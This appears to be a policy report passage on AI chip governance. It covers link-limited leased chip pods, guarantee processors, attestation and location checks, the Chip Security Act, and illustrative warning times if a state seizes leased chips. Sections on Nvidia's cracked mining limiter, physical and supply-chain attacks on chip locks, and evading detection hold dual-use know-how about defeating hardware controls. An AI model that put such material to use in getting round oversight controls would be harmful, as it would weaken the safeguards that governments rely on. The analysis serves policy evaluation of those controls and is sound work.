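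A link limit can still work if it is strict enough. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that distributed training at 100 megabits a second would cost about three times as much as centralised training, and that the cost would rise steeply at much lower speeds. These figures are rough because the model assumes smaller groups of chips than a 128-chip pod and extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 sites. Even 100 megabits a second is one-eightieth of the proposed limit. To make large training runs impractical, an authority would have to set the limit so low that some ordinary customers would notice.

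### Training that consists mostly of inference

The pod idea also assumes that training and inference are different kinds of work, which is less true than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts automatically and adjusts the model's parameters to make better attempts more likely. The chips generate these attempts by running inference, just as they would for a customer.

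Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over distributed networks, used this method for INTELLECT-2. It started with an existing 32-billion-parameter model and collected attempts from more than 800 machines or groups of machines. Epoch AI reports that the machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model, so about 80% of the computing in this training run was inference.

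A pod designed for inference could do that part of the job well. Its narrow connection can carry text out, and no one can tell from the text whether it is going to a customer or a training program. The connection would be more of a limit in the other direction, because every pod needs new copies of the model as it improves. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about a day to arrive over a 60-megabit connection. Developers can tolerate some delay by letting the chips use a version a few updates old, but a day per copy would still slow them considerably.

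A model can also give better answers without further training if it has more computing time for each question, because it can try more approaches and check its work. Ansari cites this shift of computing from training to inference as a loophole in rules based on training FLOP. A user whose pod blocked large training runs could still use it to get better results from a model they already had.

### Harm from a finished model

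Some dangerous uses require no training. CNAS names cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the design of new biological weapons as possible misuses of advanced AI. A state with a capable trained model could attempt any of these on chips that were useless for training. The chip performs the same kinds of calculation whether a company uses the model to find a flaw in its own software or a state uses it to find one in a foreign power grid.

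A chip that allows inference but blocks training protects others only from models that do not exist yet, because it can still run a dangerous model that has already been trained. Denatured uranium does not have this weakness, since a power station cannot produce a nuclear explosion by running its fuel in the normal way.

Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring every copy of a deployed model critical for many agreements, but acknowledge that it would be difficult. They find it promising to guard a data centre so well that nobody can take the model's parameters out, and then monitor what happens there. This would restrict access to that model, but it would not help if the state had its own copy or the developer had already published the parameters.

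### Rules about the work itself

An authority could instead leave the chip at full speed and try to distinguish permitted from forbidden work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for this purpose in their *Interim Report* (2024). The guarantee processor, in its protective enclosure, would apply rules that governments could update.

Under a lease, the member might declare a job before starting it. The guarantee processor could count the operations, record cryptographic fingerprints of the training data, and save occasional snapshots of the chip's memory, then check that these matched the declared job. It could also control which other chips the chip communicated with. According to Ansari, designers hope the records could even prove that a data centre had not performed a certain kind of computation, by accounting for all its chips' time. Scher and Thiergart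 thought developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

This is more precise than a link limit. An authority could let a hospital run a model at full speed and let a university train a moderately large one, while blocking any job that would take a model's total training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a new training technique made the rule obsolete, governments could agree on a new rule without replacing the chips.

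But the rule has to be one that a processor can apply. Processors can apply "no more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP" if they can add up work across chips, but they can't apply "no dangerous training." Ansari lists several ways in which the compute used in one training run can understate a model's abilities, including later fine-tuning and learning from the outputs of a larger model. A strict definition of training might catch these, but it would also catch many harmless projects.

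Recognising a workload from outside is easier when its owner cooperates. Ansari cites classifiers that used measurements such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against a user who is trying to disguise the work. Even at 95% accuracy, inspectors would have to sort out about 50 misclassified jobs a day at a data centre that ran 1,000. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining had a much simpler workload to recognise.

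The rules also have to keep working when the state they restrict has the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, think commercial security designs would often be inadequate for this, partly because chip companies hurry to release their products. They suggest that two rival blocs might each build a guarantee processor, and that a chip might lock down if the two processors' outputs differed. They also accept that any technical threshold for deciding which chips need controls will be imperfect, and want governments to monitor and renegotiate it.

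A chip with a guarantee processor is therefore a poor analogue for denatured uranium. If the processor or its enclosure fails, the state immediately has a full-strength AI chip, without having to do anything equivalent to enriching the uranium.

### Cost and delay

Defenders of link limits can reply that a limit can be useful without perfectly separating permitted uses from forbidden ones. Like the denaturing of uranium, it might make the forbidden use slow and expensive enough to discourage it.

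Suppose a state has 10,000 leased chips in 78 pods and can coordinate them over their restricted connections. In a single fast cluster, the chips could complete 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. The pods would need about 2.3 times as much compute and take 67 days, based on an extrapolation from Epoch AI's figures for the efficiency lost by training across separate sites. With 100,000 chips, the run would take about 11 days in pods, instead of three in a single cluster. These estimates ignore the time that chips spend waiting for data, which a strict limit on the connections could make much longer.

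The extra weeks could matter in a competition. Epoch AI says the compute used in frontier training runs has recently grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a state that needed 2.3 times the compute would be about six months behind a rival with the same number of fast, unrestricted chips, and one that needed six times the compute would be a little over a year behind. A government that feared losing a race might therefore decide to stay in the agreement.

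The delay is less useful for stopping a particular model. To train across leased pods, a state mainly needs software rather than an enrichment plant. Companies are openly developing much of that software for other purposes, and the state can prepare it before breaking the agreement. Better methods would also shorten the delay over the life of a lease. Al Ramiah and colleagues think fixed sets could bring modest benefits in the near term, particularly alongside cameras, cable inspections and tamper-resistant enclosures. They consider the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable".

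### Would legitimate users lose anything essential?

The consultants of 1946 said that denatured materials would serve peaceful purposes with "no essential loss of effectiveness". A chip authority could make nearly the same claim about a pod for customers who mainly want a chatbot or help writing software, because even a 60-megabit connection carries a great deal of text. A new version of a large model might take a day to load, which would be a nuisance for a company that changes models often but acceptable for most others.

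Other users would lose more. Images and video need much more bandwidth than text. Climate scientists who run one simulation on thousands of chips need fast links for the same reason as AI developers, and a processor that counts FLOP would not help them if the pods still had slow connections. A university could train a model the size of INTELLECT-1 in a single pod in about two weeks, but a member country could not build its own leading model, even for purely civilian purposes.

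A fixed set would also be harder to maintain. Rahman cites Meta's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training a large model. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure about every 16 days. Many failures do not require a new chip, but when one does, the authority needs a secure way to admit the replacement without letting the operator add extra chips. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

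Guarantee processors would burden ordinary users less if they worked as intended. Aarne and Petrie give a hypothetical example in which having two blocs supply duplicate security components raises overhead from 5% to 10%, and they think the proposal could remain viable despite that increase.

Chipmakers might resist even a small loss of speed. An industry analyst told Dark Reading that they compete to build the fastest products and would be reluctant to add controls that could slow those products down. An authority that commissioned its own chips could overrule this objection, but it would still have to persuade members to lease the chips. It could offer to run approved training projects and large simulations in its own data centres, much as the 1946 plan would have kept about half of a large atomic power industry under the Atomic Development Authority.

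## How have built-in limits on chips held up in practice?

In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, while keeping them good at graphics. By May 2022 a software company had restored full mining speed on all but two of the models. Phone locks and processor features that customers pay to unlock have held up better, but mostly against opponents weaker than a state. The control now spreading on AI chips reports a chip's location but does not limit its use.

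### Nvidia's mining limiter

Graphics cards, which draw the images in video games, do many simple calculations at once, as AI chips do. This also made them good at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for running a repetitive calculation on their computers. In early 2021, miners and gamers were competing for scarce cards. Nvidia announced a remedy in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a week before its RTX 3060 card went on sale. The card would mine Ethereum at half speed, and miners could buy a separate product made for them.

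Nvidia designed the RTX 3060's driver, the software through which a computer operates the card, to detect specific features of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about 50% (ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*). Cryptocurrencies that used a different kind of calculation could therefore still be mined at full speed. When a journalist questioned whether Nvidia had explained everything, a company spokesman replied that the limit was more than a driver setting (TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*).

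Nvidia itself caused the first failure. About three weeks after the launch, it admitted that a driver it had released for developers "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and removed the limit in some configurations. It restored the limit with a later driver, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported. Nvidia then put a revised limiter on nearly all the cards in the series.

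NiceHash, a company that provides mining software, spent the following year recovering the lost speed.

| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 with the limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases the wrong driver | Full, in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia extends the limiter to other cards | Reduced |
| August 2021 | NiceHash announces a partial unlock | About 70% |
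| May 2022 | NiceHash announces a full unlock | Full, except on two models |
| Soon afterwards | NiceHash unlocks most of the speed of those two | About 90% |

The dates and speeds of the unlocks come from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Several outlets tested the full unlock and confirmed that it worked. The tests were worth doing because a program that had promised the same thing a couple of months earlier turned out to be malware, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

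### What a leasing authority can learn from it

Nvidia's release of the wrong driver is the more worrying failure for a leasing authority, because it required no attack. Petrie's firmware licences would depend on the manufacturer never signing a version without the licence check, and Nvidia made this kind of mistake within a month. Miners who had the faulty driver had good reason to keep it, and a state breaking a lease would have the same reason to keep faulty firmware.

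The full unlock also spread easily. NiceHash included it in its mining program, so a card's owner only had to download the program. Petrie hoped that an attack on a firmware lock would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That may be true of attacks that require laboratory work on each chip, but it was not true here, because once NiceHash had found a weakness in the common design, unlocking another card took almost no effort.

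Still, the limiter did delay miners, who waited about a year after Nvidia extended it to other cards before they could use most of them at full speed. By then graphics cards had been getting cheaper for months, as The Block noted, so the shortage that had prompted the limiter was easing. A year's delay was useful to a company managing its sales during a shortage, but a leasing authority would need a much longer one. In a three-year lease, a limit that failed after a year would leave two years for forbidden training.

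The limiter's failure is weaker evidence against operating licences than against rules that depend on recognising forbidden work, such as some of those proposed for guarantee processors. The limiter had to tell mining from gaming while the card was running, whereas a licence check only has to verify a signature. Recognising forbidden training may be even harder than recognising mining, because a developer can change how it trains a model, while Ethereum's calculation was public and fixed.

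The opponents were also much weaker than a state. NiceHash wanted customers for its mining software, and its users wanted to earn more from cards they already owned. A government might put thousands of engineers on the problem and would not need to make a profit. The cheap lock did badly even against NiceHash, and it is hard to say how much better an expensive, carefully designed one would do against a government.

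### Paid features and phones

Few people have probably made a determined attempt to bypass Intel On Demand, which charges customers to unlock processor functions, because the buyers are mainly businesses that need Intel's support and will want its next processors.

Phones have faced more determined opponents. A thief has the phone in hand and wants to resell it, and the police may want the evidence inside. Phone makers have responded with frequent security updates and regular hardware changes, which have made locked phones much harder to use or extract data from.

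States have sometimes broken the built-in limits on devices in their physical possession. In 2016, after Apple refused to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, the FBI got in with help from an outside party. The FBI wanted the contents of only one phone, but a state with 10,000 leased chips of one design could afford to spend far more on breaking into the first, since the same weakness might unlock the rest.

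Most phone owners also want the lock to work, so they install updates and report stolen phones. But the operator of a leased chip might be the party the lock is meant to restrain. The success of phone security is therefore a poor guide to how well a leased chip's lock would hold up, even if engineers used the same techniques in both.

### What attestation can establish

Attestation, unlike a lock, is meant to let someone at a distance check which chip they are dealing with and whether it is running the expected software. Nvidia describes how this works in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. A program on the customer's computer collects measurements of the chip's configuration, and the chip signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that the company produced when it built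 the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Customers can have the check run daily or on demand.

A leasing authority could use this to confirm, without sending anyone to the building, that 10,000 chips were the ones it had delivered and that they were still running firmware with the licence check. But Fleet Intelligence offers this verification only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can use only the rest of the monitoring service.

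Researchers with physical access to commercial processors have defeated their attestation. Intel and AMD, which sell server processors with this feature, say it is not designed to resist such attacks. Their position makes sense for cloud computing, where customers mainly want protection from the cloud company's software and from other customers, and rely on the company to keep attackers out of the building.

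A member state under a lease would control the building, so it could admit its own engineers at night and give them months to work on the chips. If they succeeded, the authority might receive a validly signed but false statement, which could be worse than receiving nothing because it would give no reason to investigate. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, among the unsolved engineering problems. Attestation on today's chips is therefore good evidence if the operator is cooperative, but much weaker evidence if the operator is hostile.

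### How a chip can prove where it is

Attestation also makes it possible to check a chip's location by timing its replies, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

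Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to reach the chip and return. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 150 × *t* kilometres from the server. For example, a chip that replies after 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 kilometres. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables seldom run straight.

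Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, China. A server in Kuala Lumpur that sent a message to Shenzhen would wait at least about 17 milliseconds for a reply. If the chip replied in 5 milliseconds, it would have to be within 750 kilometres of the server, which rules out China but not Singapore or the Indonesian island of Sumatra. Servers in other cities could narrow the area, since each reply time limits how far the chip can be from that server.

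Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Network congestion and the time the chip takes to sign its reply both add delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. An honest owner with a poor connection might therefore fail the test, but an owner in the wrong country could not pass it by replying late. The result still depends on the chip's proof of identity, because if that proof were false, the server would be timing replies from something else.

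Satellite positioning would be less useful because, according to Transformer, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

Timing the replies also appears to be cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. For comparison, a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using servers rented from Google, so an operator might not need to build a new network.

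Google was tracking its own AI chips across its data centres for security, according to two people with knowledge of its operations quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Google owned both the chips and the buildings, which made tracking them easier than it would be for an authority.

### What a location does and does not reveal

Even a rough location is useful for export controls. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would locate chips at the country level, which was far more than American officials had. Officials could separate exported chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those that deserved an investigation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports might also spare countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries from stricter export controls.

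A supplier may not know where its products have gone, in which case its assurances are of little value to anyone else. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. He said the company had stopped selling to one customer after someone blocked some of its inspections, though it had found no proof that this customer had smuggled chips (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

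A leasing authority would learn less from a chip's location than an export-control agency does. Smuggling involves moving a chip to a forbidden country, but a member state could break a training limit by running a forbidden job in the data centre where the authority had installed the chips. Even if the state moved them from a university to a military base 50 kilometres away, the timing of the chips' replies might not reveal the move.

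Location reports could still help an authority notice theft or resale and keep its list of chips up to date. If a thousand chips stopped replying on the same day, the authority would have good reason to send inspectors, though the chips might be working normally with their connection switched off.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has moved quickly from saying it could not track its chips to requiring some customers to let it track them. In May 2025, Reuters reported that the company had publicly claimed it could not track products after selling them. That December, Nvidia introduced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could install to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and errors. Nvidia said in its announcement that the software could not change how a chip worked and that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

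On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the use of its Fleet Intelligence software by "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system estimates location from information about the servers and from communication delays. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery rather than rely on the software alone.

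The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This deployment was much larger than any trial of an operating licence on AI chips, but it included only about as many chips as a leading company uses for one large training run. Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what would happen to customers that didn't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

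*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia called the new American export measures "another hurdle", but said his company would certainly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. This is encouraging for a leasing authority because it suggests that companies will put up with monitoring in exchange for good hardware. A government might accept similar terms, though it would worry more about who received the data.

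Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software cannot stop a chip from running. When Nvidia introduced it, TechSpot pointed out that the company would have no technical means of deactivating a chip it saw in a forbidden country. Customers install and manage the software themselves, and chips can run without it.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of chip tracking compulsory. They said the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

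But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm his account. Its decision in November to require tracking from some customers still makes the association's objection harder to accept, at least for country-level location. An authority would need its own engineers to judge such claims, because manufacturers overstated the strength of a limit they wanted to advertise in 2021, and their association may have understated the feasibility of one they did not want in 2026.

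The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. As drafted, it would let companies meet the tracking requirement through data centre inspections, signed declarations or location signals from the chips, so it would not necessarily put anything new in a chip. The Argentine news site Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the signals would be the hardest option to evade. It added that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found them to be the cheapest. Companies could still choose declarations unless the Commerce Department's rules were stricter.

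On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding the bill to the annual defence package. The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that this was the last approval the bill needed from congressional leaders. Congress had not yet released or passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the bill had a good chance of becoming law. The version introduced in 2025 allowed 180 days for implementation. Critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, but IAPS thought existing chips might need only six months of work.

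Like Fleet Intelligence, the measure would show where chips were and leave them running.

### Foster's proposal for operating licences

In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted to check the location of exported chips and prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Reuters noted that preventing startup would be technically more complex. The Chip Security Act included only the location check.

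He now plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027. Infobae reports that the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and would require each processor to verify its licence before connecting. This is much closer to the operating licence a leasing authority would need, although Washington would control the licences and the main purpose would be to stop smuggling.

Foster's party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, following the elections described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help him get a hearing, but Nvidia has so far resisted this kind of control more firmly than tracking. In August 2025, while Chinese officials were questioning whether its chips contained backdoors, Nvidia said that nobody should require exported chips to have switches that can disable them remotely without the user's consent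 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). An expiring licence doesn't need a remote command, but that difference may not matter to a customer whose chips stop working.

If Foster's bill became law, it could provide the first large test of operating licences on AI chips. Smugglers would probably attack the lock early, because an unlocked chip would be worth much more to them. If they failed, that would be good news for export controls, but it would only modestly reassure a leasing authority, whose members could have better laboratories than smugglers and no need to hide the chips from their own police.

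## How much warning would there be if a country kept the chips and broke the controls?

On illustrative numbers, other governments would have more than a year of warning if the country began work on breaking the controls only after seizing the chips, but about three months if its engineers had already solved the problem in secret on a few samples. Chip controls should be judged by how long they delay a state, because nobody has shown that one can resist a state indefinitely. Ansari notes that nobody has tested the stronger designs against physical attack. Denatured uranium also only delays a state that can build an enrichment plant, which is why the IAEA uses conversion times.

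### How to measure the warning

Warning time runs from the moment other governments detect a breach to the moment the state can use what it has taken. For a fleet of leased chips it is

*W* = *B* + *F* − *D*

where *B* is the time the state needs to find a way past the control, *F* is the time it needs to refit the fleet (to apply that method to all its chips), and *D* is the time others take to detect the breach. The warning is useful only if *W* is longer than *R*, the time others need to respond. If *D* is longer than *B* and *F* together, *W* is negative, and other governments find out after the chips are already running.

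*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) contains the closest published version of this test. It models two countries that pause AI development. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader has to detect this and restart its own programme before the other catches up. The test here instead compares the time needed for detection and response with the time needed to break and refit chips.

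How long a response takes depends on its aim. An authority can cancel future deliveries in a day, but a state that planned the seizure will have expected that. Governments that want to match the state's computing power may need to build new data centres. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing from an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes 12 months, but neither notice period helps if the state ignores it.

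The other members may also have locked chips, which would slow their response. Aarne and Petrie point out that if an agreement locks everybody's chips, a country that has secretly learned to unlock its own can build a lead while the others are still working out how to unlock theirs. A leasing authority could avoid this by issuing more generous licences to loyal members. Its rules would have to allow this without the violator's consent, because a violator with a veto could block the change and remain the only state free of the old limits.

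Detection should be quick if the state openly expels the authority's staff, but it could take much longer if the state moves chips out a few at a time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A state could try to hide 100,000 chips by spreading them over a dozen or more sites, though it would then have to train over slower links between them.

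### If the work starts after the seizure

Suppose a state with 100,000 leased chips of one design expels the authority's staff, keeps the chips and tells its engineers to bypass the control. The engineers need 12 months to find a reliable method and four more to modify all the chips. Other governments need one month to be sure that the state has seized the chips and isn't just disputing access. They then have 12 + 4 − 1 = 15 months of warning, which is long enough to build even a gigawatt-scale data centre at the fastest planned speed.

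All these numbers are illustrative. The 12-month estimate matters most, and there is little evidence for it. The nearest precedent is NiceHash's year of work on Nvidia's mining limiter, which involved a weaker attacker and probably a weaker lock. If the engineers needed only six months, the warning would fall to nine months. That would still exceed the four months taken by the fastest construction so far, but it would no longer be enough time to build a gigawatt-scale site.

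### If the work was finished in secret

The state could instead spend a year experimenting on 20 of its chips while otherwise keeping to the lease, and seize the fleet only once the method works. The refit would still take four months and detection one, but the 12 months of experimenting that provided most of the warning would already be over.

| Illustrative times, counted from the seizure | Work starts after the seizure | Work finished beforehand |
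|---|---|---|
| Finding a way past the control | 12 months | None |
| Refitting the fleet | 4 months | 4 months |
| Detecting the breach | 1 month | 1 month |
| Warning | 15 months | 3 months |

Three months is less than the fastest construction time Finke cites. Stronger controls would not give much more warning unless they also slowed the refit, because the state can spend as long as it likes on the secret work.

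In both schemes, most of the delay comes from work that a state can do before it breaks the agreement. The Manhattan Project scientists described this weakness in 1946, in their statement on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They refused to count on even a year's delay unless they could be reasonably sure that no separation plants already existed.

Such assurance would be harder to get about chips. The 1946 plan would have banned national separation plants, which were then hard to hide. Chip companies need well-equipped laboratories to find out why their products fail, and Ansari expects states to use such laboratories to attack chip controls. An authority could hardly ban these laboratories, and a team working on 20 chips would not show up in satellite images or electricity bills.

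The authority's best chance is to catch the secret work before the seizure. In this example, 16 months pass between the first experiment and the day the whole fleet is running. If inspectors found a tampered chip six months into the experiments, other governments would have ten months of warning instead of three.

### What the fleet could do once it was running

A fleet of 100,000 chips, each running at the 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP a second used in the earlier examples, does about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day.

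Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The fleet could do that much computation in six days. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. The same fleet would need about 145 days for that.

Governments that mainly feared a model on the scale of Grok 4 would therefore have almost five months between the end of the warning time and the end of the training run. They would have to use pressure or force, since the locks would no longer work. For a run the size of GPT-4's, they would have less than a week. Developers can now get more out of the same amount of computing than they could in 2023, so the model would probably be better than the original GPT-4.

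### One chip at a time, or every chip at once

How long the refit takes depends on the weakness the engineers find. Some attacks require laboratory work on every chip, while others, like the NiceHash program, unlock every chip of the same design.

Ansari argues that attacks on individual chips do not scale, and that opening thousands of them this way would be economically implausible even for a highly capable state. But the state could start training before it had opened all its chips. If it opens *r* chips a day and each joins the training run at once, the opened chips will have done *r* × *t*² / 2 chip-days of work after *t* days. A run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 580,000 chip-days. At 100 chips a day, the state would finish the run in 108 days with fewer than 11,000 chips opened, although opening all its chips would take almost three years.

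| Chips opened | Whole fleet refitted | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP reached | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 1,000 days | 108 days | 538 days |
| 1,000 a day | 100 days | 34 days | 195 days |
| All at once | Immediately | 6 days | 145 days |

These figures are optimistic for the state, because they leave out spoiled chips and any time the training run loses when new chips are added. Even so, they show that slow, chip-by-chip work protects much better against the largest training runs than against smaller ones. The authority should therefore calculate the warning time from the number of chips a forbidden run needs, not from the size of the fleet.

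Some violations need very few chips. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state would have to compromise a large number to get around rules on developing models, but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning or using them, at least on a small scale. One compromised chip might be enough to take a powerful model out of the protected system. A state that had prepared in secret would give no warning in that case, because it would not have to refit a whole fleet of chips.

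Chip designers can try to ensure that anyone who breaks the controls on one chip has to repeat the work on every other chip. Petrie proposes thousands of security blocks for this purpose. The same chip could contain several kinds of block, based on different kinds of cryptography or none, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the chip. A stolen signing key could also unlock many chips at once, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key.

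Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through supply-chain sabotage than through laboratory attacks. If a state's agents added a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, it could affect an entire production run. The state would receive chips it already knew how to open and would have almost nothing left to break or refit. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished chips very thoroughly, which would give a 63% chance of including at least one chip from a bad batch of 1,000, but less than 10% for a batch of 100. They would also distribute chips at random, so that a state could not count on receiving the ones its agents had altered.

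### The case for tamper evidence

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* distinguishes hardware that shows signs of interference afterwards from hardware that reacts to it, for example by deleting its secrets or destroying itself. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof chip as a tamper-evident one with enforcement built in, and rate it as moderately feasible with one to five years of development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says tamper-proof chips that refuse forbidden work would be particularly useful because they would do so even in a data centre that inspectors did not know about, but it also warns of major technical challenges and serious trade-offs.

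Ansari thinks governments should aim for tamper evidence, because a well-equipped state can probably defeat any individual chip. The control only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and non-state groups, but it has to ensure that tampering by a state leaves traces. Others could find these later by carrying out inspections, cutting open sample chips, or spotting discrepancies in a register. The IAEA works in a similar way. Its inspectors cannot physically stop a government from diverting material, but they try to make sure that others find out.

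The warning-time formula supports this argument, with one reservation. Tamper resistance lengthens *B*, and tamper evidence shortens *D*. Against a state that prepares in secret, shortening *D* helps more, because the state can take the time that a long *B* requires. Once the state has expelled the inspectors, however, any remaining delay has to come from tamper resistance, so an authority would need both resistance and evidence.

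Inspectors who rely on tamper evidence also have a deadline. In the example, the state needs 16 months from its first experiment to a working fleet. Inspectors therefore have 12 months to find the experiments if other governments need four months to respond, but only four months if the response takes 12.

Random checks are a poor way to find so few chips. If the state had tampered with 20 of the 100,000 chips, inspectors who examined 1,000 at random would have an 18% chance of picking at least one of the 20. For a 95% chance, they would have to examine about 14,000. Random checks would be very good at catching a secret refit, though. With 5,000 tampered chips in the fleet, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some.

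A modest chance of detection can still deter a state. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of catching a cheating state in time is enough to make cheating no more attractive than complying. Inspectors could reach that figure by examining about 1,900 chips within the deadline. But a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, and the 32% figure depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration.

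It may be more effective to account for every chip, since a state that takes 20 chips to a laboratory would have to explain where they are. Aarne and Petrie suggest a register of chips, cameras in the data centres, and a log in each chip that records when it was off. The operator would explain any gaps. They also suggest sending failed chips to a trusted facility to be destroyed. They warn that if some chips go missing by accident, a government can plausibly deny having taken others. If a fleet of 100,000 lost 100 chips a year this way, the loss of another 20 might not look suspicious.

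The inspectors' job would be much harder if the same chips were on sale elsewhere. The state could buy some through a front company, experiment on those, and leave every leased chip untouched until the day it seized them.

### Whether delay favours the authority

Chips go out of date, which makes a long delay more useful to the authority. If frontier compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow more than sixfold in the 16 months a state needs if it starts after the seizure. It will grow only about 1.6-fold during a four-month refit, when the authority most needs the chips to fall behind.

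Better algorithms let a state do more with old chips. Aarne and Petrie argue that the same improvements usually also help those with more computing power, who should therefore stay ahead and could use their better models to defend themselves.

Both arguments depend on the rest of the world continuing to advance. If the lease is meant to cap training, the remaining members' models will be about as capable as they were when the state broke away, and the chips will be nearly as dangerous as when they were seized. In Gan's model, this could get worse the longer a pause lasts. The country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the start, but 8.6 months if it starts cheating after one year and 5.7 after two, because its stock of computing power has grown in the meantime. If it starts after one year and the leader takes ten months to notice, it has already caught up. The model's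 inputs come from a scenario and are not estimates of any real country's abilities.

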